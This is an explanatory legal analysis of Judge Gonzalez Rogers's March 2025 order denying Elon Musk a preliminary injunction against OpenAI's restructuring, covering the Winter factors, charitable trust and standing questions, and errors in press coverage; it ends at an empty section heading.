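# The March 2025 order refusing Musk an injunction against OpenAI's restructuring, and how it was reported

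## The lawsuit and the test for a preliminary injunction

In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of turning a charity he had helped found and fund into a business. In November 2024 he asked the federal court in Oakland, California, to halt OpenAI's planned restructuring until the case was over. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. Her 16-page ruling, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), denied all four prohibitions he requested but offered him an early trial on his main claim. Headlines led with the refusal, and some commentators objected that this missed what mattered.

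### OpenAI, Musk's money and the 2024 plan

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. They thought someone other than Google should develop artificial general intelligence, and they wrote into the founding documents that OpenAI was not "organized for the private gain of any person". By 2017 they doubted that donations could pay for the work. The other three leaned towards adding a for-profit affiliate. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and in September he told them he would stop giving unless they committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board on 20 February 2018 but kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020. Neither side disputes these facts, which come from a later ruling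 by the same judge, dated 15 January 2026 and published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled and that capped returns to investors and employees. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property to the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and $2 billion more in 2021, then agreed in January 2023 to invest another $10 billion. By the time Musk sued, most of OpenAI's work already took place inside a for-profit company, though the nonprofit still controlled that company and had a claim on any profits above the cap.

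The December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the subsidiary. OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it, valued by independent financial advisers, and would run charitable programmes in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors at the scale it now needed wanted ordinary equity. It also argued that the shares would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, described the proposal as a typical public benefit corporation alongside "an entirely separate nonprofit".

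The judge called the planned change a "conversion", a convenient but slightly misleading term. Under the plan at the time, the charity would have remained a charity but stopped controlling the company. OpenAI later carried out a different version of the plan.

Accounts differ on how much Musk gave OpenAI. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint*, his lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), counted "more than $44 million in cash alone". The judge used that figure in March 2025 and called it undisputed, and Musk's lawyer spoke of about $45 million in court. But her January 2026 ruling put the total at approximately $38 million, as did coverage of the trial. Rent does not explain the gap, since the lower total already includes $12.7 million for office space. OpenAI said Musk supplied less than a third of the $137 million it raised in cash, which is consistent with any of these figures.

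### From the state court to the injunction motion

Musk first sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on 29 February 2024, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction*. ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation* recounts his claim that Altman and Brockman had agreed with him to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. On 11 June, the day before a scheduled hearing, he withdrew the case. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024) explained that he did so "without prejudice", which left him free to file it again.

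Musk filed again on 5 August, in federal court. The new suit contained 15 claims, up from five in the state suit, according to Law360's *Elon Musk Takes 2nd Swing At Suing OpenAI Founders* (2024). The complaint called the affair a "textbook tale of altruism versus greed", a phrase quoted in ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI*.

On 14 November 2024, an amended complaint raised the number of claims to 26, including contract, fraud, antitrust, false advertising and racketeering claims. Claim 20, breach of charitable trust, eventually mattered most. A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated property only for a stated charitable purpose, and Musk argued that his donations had created one.

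The amendment also added two plaintiffs: Musk's AI company xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member. The new defendants were Microsoft; Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft; and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who had attended OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also named as a defendant, but only because Musk's side had asked him to join as a plaintiff and he had not yet agreed. Toberoff and Parkkinen gave three reasons for the new version. They said the conversion, which the August complaint had only anticipated, was now "in full swing", with investment banks at work and a two-year deadline. They also alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft were extracting promises from investors not to fund rivals, and that OpenAI's safety practices had become "affirmatively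 harmful".

In *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, filed on 29 November, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024) asked the judge to forbid four kinds of conduct, including the conversion, while the case lasted. They argued only four of the 26 claims, on which they said "the public record alone" showed the defendants' conduct to be illegal. This was a reasonable way to move fast, but it meant asking for a drastic order based largely on press reports, old emails and Musk's sworn complaint. It also meant challenging the restructuring four weeks before OpenAI published its terms.

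### What a plaintiff must show

A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops a party from doing something until the case is decided. Courts grant few of them, mainly because the judge has to rule before a trial has tested the evidence and may restrain a defendant who turns out to have done nothing wrong. The US Supreme Court (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, called the preliminary injunction "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right".

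*Winter* concerned the US Navy's use of sonar in training at sea, and federal courts still take their test from it. Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc., 555 U.S. 7 (2008)* (2008) summarises the four things a plaintiff must establish, which lawyers know as the Winter factors:

- The plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits. The merits are the substance of a legal claim, as opposed to questions of procedure, timing or who may sue.
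- The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, meaning harm that money or a later judgment could not put right.
- The balance of equities favours the plaintiff. Roughly, the judge compares what the defendant would suffer under an injunction with what the plaintiff would suffer without one.
- An injunction is in the public interest.

The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible. It then ruled for the Navy without deciding whether the environmental groups were likely to win their case, because the need for realistic training outweighed the harm they feared. A court can therefore refuse an injunction even when the plaintiff has a good claim.

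California falls under the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court weighs the factors on a sliding scale, so a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on another. A plaintiff who cannot show that he will probably win may still get an injunction if he raises "serious questions going to the merits" and the balance of hardships tips sharply in his favor. He must still show likely irreparable injury and a public interest in the injunction. At a minimum, every plaintiff must show "a fair chance of success on the merits" or raise questions serious enough to deserve a trial, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California put it, quoting earlier Ninth Circuit decisions. Musk's lawyers argued that they met either version of the test.

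A plaintiff with an even chance of winning fails the ordinary test, which requires likely success, but may still get an injunction under the sliding scale, depending on how strong they are on the other factors.

A judge who grants or denies a preliminary injunction is making a prediction about the case. A week before the Oakland order, in a dispute over lawyers' fees, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a preliminary injunction rests "in part on a prediction of the likelihood of success on the merits", as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Lackey v. Stinnie*. He also described winning one as "a transient victory", according to SCOTUSblog.

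In an invented example, a woman gives a meadow to a village trust and later learns that the trust plans to build houses on it. She sues, and asks the judge to stop the building work until trial. Her only evidence is two friendly letters about "keeping the place green". The judge thinks they could be read either way and refuses. A year later the trust has to hand over its minute book, which records a promise never to build, and she wins, though some of the houses may already be standing. In a second version, she has a letter containing what looks like an explicit promise not to build, work is due to start on Monday, and the judge grants the injunction. At trial it emerges that nobody ever sent the letter, so she loses and the trust builds. The first judge made no mistake in either version, because each ruling fitted the evidence available at the time.

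### The hearing of 4 February 2025

The judge was to hear the motion in January but postponed the hearing after Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the Pacific Palisades wildfire had destroyed his house. The three-hour hearing took place in Oakland on 4 February. OpenAI argued in its court papers that the order Musk wanted would "debilitate" its business to benefit his own AI company.

Gonzalez Rogers began by telling Toberoff that she rarely granted such motions, and then asked when he would be ready for trial. He protested that he had come to argue about an injunction. She replied that she did not grant injunctions "unless I know what the endgame is", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). She had last granted one in 2020, and only in part, in the dispute between Epic Games and Apple over the App Store. That trial had followed within eight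 months. In Musk's case, the dates discussed were mid-2026 at the earliest, and more likely early 2027. The trial date mattered because freezing a company's structure for two years is a much heavier imposition than an eight-month pause.

She also thought the request too broad. The wording Musk proposed, she said, "would effectively have me running the business".

The judge's most widely reported remark was that irreparable harm was "a stretch" in a case of "billionaires versus billionaires". Reports differed on which harm she meant. *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn’t stopped* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) presented the remark as a comment on the harm Musk would suffer if the conversion went ahead. In Law360's longer account, she was replying to Toberoff's argument that xAI was losing investors, and had just pointed out that Musk had already raised $11 billion. Law360's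 context seems more likely, because success in fundraising undercuts a complaint about lost investors but has little to do with what happens to a charity's assets. However, her words as quoted were general enough to cover both.

The judge asked why anyone would donate $45 million without a written contract. Toberoff answered that Musk and Altman had been very close, that the relationship was "built on trust", and that emails and texts recorded the terms. The judge was not persuaded, saying, "It's just a lot of money to do on a handshake."

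Gonzalez Rogers also pressed OpenAI and Microsoft. She said she had "significant concerns" about the two people with Microsoft ties who had attended OpenAI's board, and she could not see why Templeton was there except to pass on what Templeton heard. When Toberoff asked why Altman had filed no sworn statement denying that he had told investors to avoid rivals, the judge said "That's fair. Where is it?" and gave OpenAI until the end of the week to produce one, as Courthouse News' *Federal judge expects Musk-OpenAI lawsuit will go to trial* (2025) reported.

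At the hearing, the judge made plain her doubts about the injunction, but she was equally clear that the case itself would survive. Wilts and Miller (2025) reported in *Musk, xAI motion for preliminary injunction viewed with skepticism by US judge* that she expected some of the claims to withstand motions to dismiss. She thought the state-law claims, which include the charitable trust claim, were probably plausible, and was less sure of the antitrust claims. "Something is going to trial in this case," she said. She called Musk's story "plausible" and said he would have to tell it on the witness stand.

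Six days later, Musk offered $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers. OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge to add the offer letter to the record, arguing that Musk could not consistently say the charity's assets must stay where they are and also try to buy them. Musk's side called the offer "entirely irrelevant" to the motion. The judge had both arguments before her when she ruled on 4 March.

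## What the order decided and what it left open

Musk wanted the court to stop the defendants from doing four things, or anything "tending to have the effect of" doing them, until the case ended:

- making or enforcing agreements with investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors, such as xAI
- sharing directors between OpenAI and Microsoft, or benefiting from sensitive information obtained that way
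- furthering the conversion, or transferring any of OpenAI's material assets, including its intellectual property
- having OpenAI do business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest

Read literally, the last item would have covered the nonprofit's dealings with its own for-profit subsidiary, because Microsoft had invested billions in the subsidiary. The US District Court for the Northern District of California denied all four requests. Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote at the start of the order that Musk was seeking "the ultimate relief of the case" early, on a "cursory record" and without a trial.

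### Investors, shared directors and self-dealing

Musk and xAI said that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round not to back rivals. They called this an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Their main evidence was three news articles, which the judge called "classic hearsay", meaning second-hand statements that a court ordinarily cannot accept as proof of what they assert. She could still consider hearsay at this stage, but she gave the articles little weight, and xAI admitted that it could not produce a declaration from any investor.

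Altman had denied the boycott allegation in a sworn declaration. He said OpenAI had told certain investors only that they would lose access to its confidential information if they made non-passive investments in competitors. The judge did not decide who was right, but she found no evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a boycott. She also found no irreparable harm to xAI, which had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

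Gonzalez Rogers rejected the request about shared directors because the claim came too late, despite the concern she had voiced at the hearing. Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023 and Templeton gave up her observer's seat in July 2024, but Musk did not add the claim until November 2024. His lawyers relied on the rule that a defendant cannot escape a lawsuit by stopping the illegal conduct, since he might start again. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the rule applies only if the conduct was still going on when the claim was filed, and here it had already ended. As evidence that the arrangement might resume, Musk's lawyers had little more than interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about leaving.

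On self-dealing, the judge addressed only who may sue and did not reach the question of whether Altman had enriched himself. The California statute reserves such claims for the attorney general and, once he has joined the case, for the charity itself, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone he authorises. Musk and Zilis said they were former members, but the statute covers only current ones. They had asked the attorney general for authorisation, but he had not replied.

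Musk lost more than the injunction, because the defendants had also asked the judge to dismiss claims outright, and she did so in three footnotes. She removed Musk personally from the boycott claim in footnote 3, leaving xAI to pursue it. She dismissed the claim about shared directors in footnote 8 and the self-dealing claim in footnote 13. OpenAI (2026) cited footnote 13, together with a later ruling, for the broader point that Musk could not seek remedies on the nonprofit's behalf, but the footnote itself concerns only one claim under one statute.

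### The emails and the toss-up

Gonzalez Rogers spent less than four pages on the request to stop the conversion. The two sides disagreed about whether Musk's donations had created an enforceable contract or a charitable trust. She took the law from *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, a California appeal about a gift to a medical school. The judge in that appeal, Vogel (2005), explained that a charitable trust needs property, a charitable purpose and a proper sign that the giver intended to create a trust. Musk had plainly given money to a charity, so the dispute was about whether he had intended to create a trust.

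A donor can also make a conditional gift, which the recipient forfeits by breaking the condition. California courts prefer to treat a restricted gift as a trust, because forfeiture is harsh and a trust lets someone enforce the donor's purpose. Gonzalez Rogers quoted this preference, but it gives Musk limited help because it guides a court in choosing between two kinds of restricted gift, and OpenAI denied that his gifts were restricted at all.

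Musk's lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen, overstated the similarity when they argued that his donations were "in no material way different" from the gift in the UCLA case. The donor there gave $1 million for a professorship under a signed agreement that required annual accounts and named another medical school to receive the money if UCLA broke the terms. The case also reached Vogel at a stage when the court had to accept the donor's reading of an ambiguous agreement, whereas Musk had to bring evidence because he was asking for an injunction.

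Musk submitted emails as evidence. In June 2015 Altman described a plan for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied "Agree on all." In March 2016 Brockman set out the organisation's altruistic aims, and Musk answered "Sounds good." A month later Musk wrote that no one company or person should control AI, and that this was why they had created OpenAI. Some of the other material is barely relevant. In one message he congratulates the founders on a good start, and in another he complains of the "extreme mental stress" that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him. He also submitted posts on X from 2023 and 2024, but he wrote them years after his last payment, so they can hardly show what he intended when he gave.

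The emails from 2017 are better evidence. In August, after Zilis described a corporate structure that Altman and Brockman had proposed, Musk told her to encourage them to "go start a company". In September, he warned that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied enthusiastically. According to the judge's January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw, Brockman also told Zilis he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure".

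The September exchange comes closest to a condition on a gift, and Musk's lawyers argued that he had made his intention clear by then at the latest. They also said he gave at least $10.275 million in cash afterwards, which is a little under a quarter of the total by their figures. To bring the rest of the money under a trust, they needed the vaguer emails from 2015 and 2016.

The judge noted that, beyond the emails, there was no contract or gift document with terms and conditions. She still rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence its founders had solicited Musk's donations on the basis of these commitments. She called the emails "highly suggestive" and pointed out that Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk when they thought he was upset.

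Against that, she cited an exhibit to Musk's own complaint, which implied that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. That would not cancel anyone else's promise, but it makes it harder to argue that nonprofit status was a fixed condition of every gift. On balance, she found that the emails did not meet the "high burden" for a preliminary injunction, and she called the likelihood of success on the merits "a toss-up".

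The judge called one step in Musk's case a toss-up, "the threshold question of whether a charitable trust was created". To win at trial, Musk would also have to show that the conversion breached the trust, and she did not say how likely he was to do so.

### The findings that depend on a trust

After calling the merits a toss-up, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the remaining Winter factors were "derivative of, and dependent on, the first". Her discussion of them sounds favourable to Musk, but most of it is based on an assumption.

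| Factor | Condition she attached | What follows if it is met |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | "If a trust was indeed created" | Preventing or remedying a breach would be in the public interest |
| Balance of equities | "if a trust was created", and "in the context of a breach" | The balance "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs" |

On the equities, the judge saw no inequity in an injunction preserving OpenAI's corporate form, "as long as the process proceeds in an expedited manner", because Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. Fortune (2025) interpreted the judge as having strongly indicated that she would be inclined to block the conversion if Musk proved that a trust existed. That is a fair reading provided the condition is kept, though Musk would also need to prove a breach.

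It is harder to tell whether the order decided the question of irreparable harm. Musk's lawyers said the harm was the abuse of donors' money and tax deductions. At the hearing, the judge paraphrased their complaint as saying that people should not be able to take a tax deduction for giving to a nonprofit that then turns the money over to for-profit enterprises, and they accepted the paraphrase. In the order, she agreed that "significant and irreparable harm is incurred" when public money pays for turning a nonprofit into a for-profit. She did not make that statement conditional on a trust having been created.

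The sentence is probably still conditional. She introduced this factor as "likewise similar" to the other two, just after writing that all of them depended on the first. The sentence is also general, and she did not find that OpenAI was using public money in this way. On the other hand, if subsidised donations paid for OpenAI's technology, they did so whether or not Musk's emails attached terms to his own donations. But even if she meant the sentence unconditionally, she was describing a harm to the public, and the test is whether the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm.

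Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit-law expert at UCLA, found the tax argument odd when she discussed the order on 80,000 Hours' podcast, in an episode titled *Emergency pod*. She said that Musk's deduction was a benefit to Musk, and that only the tax authorities could really take a position on it. As far as she knew, OpenAI had made little income for its tax exemption to shelter, and its for-profit subsidiary would owe tax on commercial earnings anyway. Musk's lawyers had a more conventional argument available, that unwinding a completed conversion would be "grievously costly, complex, and burdensome". That argument fits more easily with the idea of harm that a later judgment cannot repair, but the judge did not mention it in this passage.

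Chan Loui also objected to tying the public interest to Musk's gift. She told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's assets are charitable because of its own commitments to the public, regardless of what Musk expected when he donated. The order lends her some support. To assess the public interest, Gonzalez Rogers turned to OpenAI's incorporation documents, which dedicate it exclusively to charitable or educational purposes and promise that it will seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". Those commitments do not depend on who funded OpenAI. But the claim before the judge was Musk's, and she could not grant him an injunction based on a claim that belonged to the public.

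### Musk's standing and his bid

OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked standing to bring the trust claim. Under California's Corporations Code section 5142, those who may sue over a breach of charitable trust include the charity's members, officers and directors, the attorney general or anyone he authorises, and a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. Musk had left OpenAI years before, so the judge reasoned in footnote 11 that his standing had to come from an interest in its assets. She found his standing "as a settlor" sufficient for the purposes of this motion and refused to dismiss the claim on that ground.

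She based this on a change in trust law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under the second Restatement of Trusts, from 1959, a settlor could not enforce a charitable trust merely because he had created it. Halbach was drafting the third Restatement's section on standing when he called that rule counterintuitive in *Standing To Enforce Trusts* (2008). He argued that a living donor obviously has a special interest in seeing the trust's purpose carried out. He also pointed out that attorneys general often lack the resources or information to police charities, and that legislatures had begun to let settlors sue.

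Halbach wanted to limit that right. When many people had given, he thought only major contributors should count as settlors, and someone who made a restricted gift to a nonprofit should be able to sue only to enforce the restriction. Musk would probably count as a major contributor, since he supplied somewhat under a third of OpenAI's early cash. Whether he meets the second condition depends on whether the emails show that his gifts were restricted.

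Footnote 11 is somewhat circular, because Musk is a settlor only if his gifts created a trust, which the judge had just called a toss-up. She seems to have assumed that a trust existed to decide who could enforce it, which is a normal way to handle a question that comes before the merits. Her finding on standing applied only to this motion. OpenAI (2025) challenged his standing again that October in a motion for summary judgment (a request to decide a claim without a trial), and also argued that no trust existed.

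Footnote 10 discusses Musk's offer of $97.375 billion for OpenAI's assets. The judge granted OpenAI's request to put the offer letter on the record but called the request moot, because Musk had failed to meet his burden even without it. Piedmont Exedra reported that she had denied the request. The judge also wrote that the bid "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm", but didn't explain why. Presumably she meant that Musk could not easily argue that transferring the charity's assets would cause irreparable harm when he had offered to buy all of them himself.

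That comment seems to conflict with her agreement, one page later, that funding a conversion with public money does irreparable harm. The two are consistent if harm to the public is separate from harm to Musk, but she did not draw that distinction. The comment did not decide any issue, since she wrote that she "need not consider" the bid.

### Why a toss-up was not enough

In their motion, Musk's lawyers Toberoff and Parkkinen listed as a separate issue whether his claims raised questions serious enough for an injunction "even in the absence of a likelihood of success on the merits". The Ninth Circuit's sliding-scale test allows such injunctions. Gonzalez Rogers set out that test in her summary of the law, but when she discussed the charitable trust claim, she did not address whether a toss-up satisfied it. She wrote only that Musk had not shown a likelihood of success "sufficient to obtain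 an injunction".

A toss-up seems to qualify as a serious question, especially one the judge thought worth an early trial. So if Musk failed on the sliding scale, he must have failed on the other factors.

The most likely explanation is her remark that those factors depended on the first. The equities and the public interest favored Musk only if a trust existed, so they could not independently offset the toss-up on the first factor. This reasoning is coherent, but it could also shut out many of the uncertain cases that the sliding scale is meant to help, because a plaintiff's hardship usually counts only if he is right about his legal claim.

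Her wording offers a narrower explanation. The rule requires the balance of hardships to tip "sharply", but she wrote that the equities would "certainly" tip towards Musk, which leaves open by how much. She did not weigh OpenAI's warning that an injunction would debilitate its business. Her comment on the bid also suggests some doubt about irreparable harm, which Musk had to show even under the sliding scale.

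An early trial would also have made an injunction less necessary by shortening Musk's wait for a decision, but the order did not stop OpenAI from completing the conversion before the trial began.

Lawyers who commented that week mostly pointed to the high standard for an injunction. Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus professor at Stanford Law School, told Piedmont Exedra that the court saw "potential merit in Musk's claim" but needed more evidence before imposing such an extreme remedy. Chan Loui also called the standard very high. Both comments describe the judge's caution well, but they do not settle the point, because courts commonly invoke the sliding scale when evidence is incomplete. The omission is a gap in the order's reasoning, though it probably did not change the result, given the judge's doubts at the hearing about both irreparable harm and the breadth of what Musk wanted.

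### The offer of an early trial

Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on whether the conversion was lawful or whether it would breach a trust. She also did not examine the terms that OpenAI had published in December 2024. In her conclusion, she wrote of the potential for harm "if a conversion contrary to law occurred".

Because of that potential harm and the public interest at stake, the judge was "prepared to expedite trial to the fall of 2025" on the charitable trust claim, and "potentially" on the related contract claims. In return, she would require a stay of all "ancillary claims", which would put the rest of the lawsuit on hold, presumably including xAI's antitrust case. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028, so the offer would bring Musk's main claim forward by more than a year.

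She set no trial date. She told the two sides to discuss the offer, file a joint statement of no more than eight pages by 14 March, and return to court on 21 March.

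## How the order was reported, and where the corrections went wrong

Within days of the ruling, several commentators complained that the press had missed its importance. The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, conceded that Musk had lost "in a narrow sense" but thought the order could still derail OpenAI's restructuring. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, posted on Twitter that people were "sleeping on huge news", and said the post drew a couple of million views. They had a point about the headlines, but both gave the wrong reason for the judge's refusal, and this mistake affected what they expected to happen next.

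### Headlines and stories

Most headlines mentioned only the refusal. Typical examples are City AM's *Judge rejects Elon Musk's bid to block OpenAI's for-profit shift*, Washington Examiner's *Federal judge denies Musk's bid to block OpenAI from for-profit conversion* (2025), Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, Fox Business' *Federal judge denies Musk move to block OpenAI's shift to for-profit model* and NBC San Diego's *Judge denies Musk's attempt to block OpenAI from becoming for-profit entity*, a CNBC story. Firstpost's *Elon Musk fails to stop OpenAI's transition to for-profit business* (2025) sounds more final, though the rest of that headline mentions the injunction. Ars Technica used *Elon Musk loses initial attempt to block OpenAI's for-profit conversion*, where "initial" hints that the case was continuing.

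Other outlets mentioned the trial in their headlines. Reuters used *Judge denies Musk's bid to halt OpenAI's for-profit shift, fast tracks trial*. TheWrap's headline, *Elon Musk's Request to Stop OpenAI From Going For-Profit Blocked by Judge*, ended with "Trial Fast Tracked Instead". Fortune ran the Associated Press story by O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) as *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*, followed by "but she'd be happy to hold a trial". A Pennsylvania site ran the same story under the headline *Judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*, followed by "but welcomes trial".

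Editors sometimes left the trial out of a headline even though the reporters had mentioned it in the first sentence. Egypt Independent, for example, ran an agency story credited to Reuters under the headline *Judge denies Elon Musk's bid to stop OpenAI*.

| Report | Trial in the headline? | Trial in the story | Accurate about the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC San Diego | No | Not mentioned | No, and it implied that Musk's main claim was dead |
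| City AM | No | "agreed to fast-track a trial" | No, she only offered one |
| Ars Technica | No | "expedited the case" | No, she only offered to |
| Reuters | Yes | "agreed to a fast-track trial" | No, she only offered one |
| TheWrap | Yes | "could start as early as the fall" | Yes in that phrase, but the headline treats the trial as settled |
| O'Brien and Ortutay | Yes | "offered to hold a trial" | Yes |
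| Washington Examiner | No | "willing" to expedite | Yes |
| Fox Business | No | "gearing up to expedite" | Roughly |
| Law360 | No | Mentioned as an offer | Yes |

Only three of these nine headlines mention the trial, but eight of the stories do. None said the lawsuit was over, and The Washington Times (2025) said explicitly that the judge had not dismissed it.

It was reasonable to lead with the refusal, which left OpenAI free to go ahead with the restructuring, whereas the trial was only an offer. The refusal was also the least surprising part of the order, since Gonzalez Rogers had made her doubts clear at the hearing. Rose Chan Loui, the UCLA nonprofit-law expert, told 80,000 Hours she was not surprised by it.

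Leaving out the judge's "toss-up" remark was more misleading. Law360 and Courthouse News, which mainly cover the courts, reported it, but Reuters, the Associated Press, CNBC, City AM and TheWrap did not. The Associated Press and TheWrap both quoted the judge as writing that "Musk has not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits". In the order, she began that sentence by writing that the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up" and ended it with "sufficient to obtain an injunction". Without those parts, the quotation sounds as if she expected Musk to lose.

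### Errors in the news reports

The clearest error is in the CNBC story that NBC San Diego ran, which said Musk "can't move forward in his legal efforts" to stop the conversion, although "other aspects" of the lawsuit could proceed. The judge proposed nearly the opposite. She offered an early trial on the conversion and would have put most of the other aspects on hold to make room for it.

City AM reversed the judge's reasoning. It reported that Musk had not met the criteria for an injunction, then added that she "cited" the public interest and the potential for harm from an unlawful conversion. Its next sentence began "Still, she agreed to fast-track a trial", so a reader would conclude that the public interest had counted against Musk. In the order, she gave both as reasons for offering the trial. Reuters had used the same quotation correctly, so perhaps someone at City AM cut too much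 from an agency report.

Ars Technica's subheading said the judge had ruled that OpenAI "can proceed" with the change. She had declined to stop OpenAI for the time being, but she had not approved its plan.

The most common mistake was to report the judge's offer of an expedited trial as a decision to hold one. Reuters correctly described her as "prepared to expedite a trial" in its first version, but wrote in a longer update that she had "agreed to" one. The update also garbled the legal test. Reuters had first written that Musk had not met "the high burden required for a preliminary injunction", but changed this to say that he "does not have" the burden, which makes no sense. TheWrap repeated the phrase and credited Reuters.

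Reuters also reported that the judge wanted to resolve the lawsuit quickly, and The Washington Times wrote much the same. But her offer to move quickly covered only the trust claim and possibly the related contract claims.

These are small mistakes for reporters working overnight on a 16-page order. But the difference between offering an early trial and deciding to hold one mattered, because the parties had not yet accepted the judge's condition for it.

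### What the two sides said

Both sides claimed to be pleased with the decision. OpenAI questioned Musk's motives in a statement quoted by O'Brien and Ortutay. "This has always been about competition," it said, adding that his own emails showed he had wanted to merge a for-profit OpenAI into Tesla.

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said he was pleased that the judge had "offered an expedited trial on the core claims". "Offered" was a more careful verb than several news reports used. But in a fuller version of his statement, carried by Reuters, he said the court itself had called the issues "urgent", when Gonzalez Rogers had called them "allegedly more urgent". Toberoff also said he looked forward to a jury confirming that Altman had taken Musk's contributions "knowing full well" that they were for the public's benefit.

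OpenAI (2025) published a longer statement on 14 March, titled *The court rejects Elon's latest attempt to slow OpenAI down*. It quoted the judge's sentence about likelihood of success but, like the news agencies, left out the half about the toss-up. It also didn't mention the offer of an early trial, although both sides' responses to that offer were due to the judge that day.

OpenAI also said in its statement that the judge had dismissed "several of his claims from the case entirely". She had dismissed two of the 26 claims entirely and removed Musk from a third, which xAI could still pursue. OpenAI then denied that it planned any "conversion" of the nonprofit. That is a fair criticism of the word, but it does not answer Musk's complaint about the charity giving up the company.

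### Was it a win for Musk?

Michael Dorff, who directs a business-law institute at UCLA, told Lovely that the order was "a big win for Musk". Meyer (2025) repeated the phrase in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, published in Fortune on 7 March. Dorff reasoned that a pending trial, on a claim the judge had allowed to survive, would be "a pretty big impediment" to OpenAI moving quickly. According to Lovely, investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round could ask for their $6.6 billion back if the restructuring was not complete by October 2026.

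Half of this argument depends on the early trial, which Lovely and Meyer both described as settled for the autumn. Reuters had made the same mistake, but it mattered more to their argument, because a trial in 2027 or 2028 would have put much less pressure on OpenAI's timetable. The other half is sound. The judge refused OpenAI's request to throw out the trust claim for lack of standing, which is a real gain for a plaintiff, though far from a win.

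Joseph Grundfest of Stanford also called the order a win, in a Bay City News article carried by Piedmont Exedra. NBC Bay Area's version of the article, *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), had "still wins big" in its headline. Grundfest read the judge as concluding that "there might well be a charitable trust", which is a fair paraphrase of a toss-up. His view that she saw a possible "serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan goes further than the order, because she never examined the plan's terms.

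The article in Piedmont Exedra added that the order gave Musk practical advantages, because an early trial would let his lawyers obtain internal documents and question OpenAI's leaders under oath, and the judge's interest in the public stakes might unsettle investors. It also suggested that she had weakened OpenAI's attempt to portray Musk as a jealous competitor, at least for the moment. This last point is doubtful, because the article omitted her remark that his bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm, which gives OpenAI's portrayal some support. The article also wrongly reported that she had rejected an injunction on "securities claims", when Musk's motion contained none.

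Meyer was more cautious about Musk's prospects. He quoted Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business-law professor at Delaware Law School, who compared a donor to a parent who cannot dictate whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. Without a binding contract, she said, a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert. She asked whether Altman's September 2017 reply to Musk was an "illusory promise", words that sound like a promise but commit the speaker to nothing, and "I remain enthusiastic" could easily be that.

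But Meyer also wrote that the lawsuit contained four claims and that the judge had dismissed three of them completely. He had confused the lawsuit with the injunction motion, which argued four of the lawsuit's 26 claims. A reader of his article would think that only the trust claim was left.

He also said that OpenAI's directors might be personally liable if they pushed through a conversion that a court later found illegal. Chan Loui thought the risk was small. She said directors normally carry insurance and would be covered if they had used ordinary business judgement and reviewed the information diligently. They might lose that protection if they were reckless, but she hoped they were nowhere near that.

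### The mistake about standing

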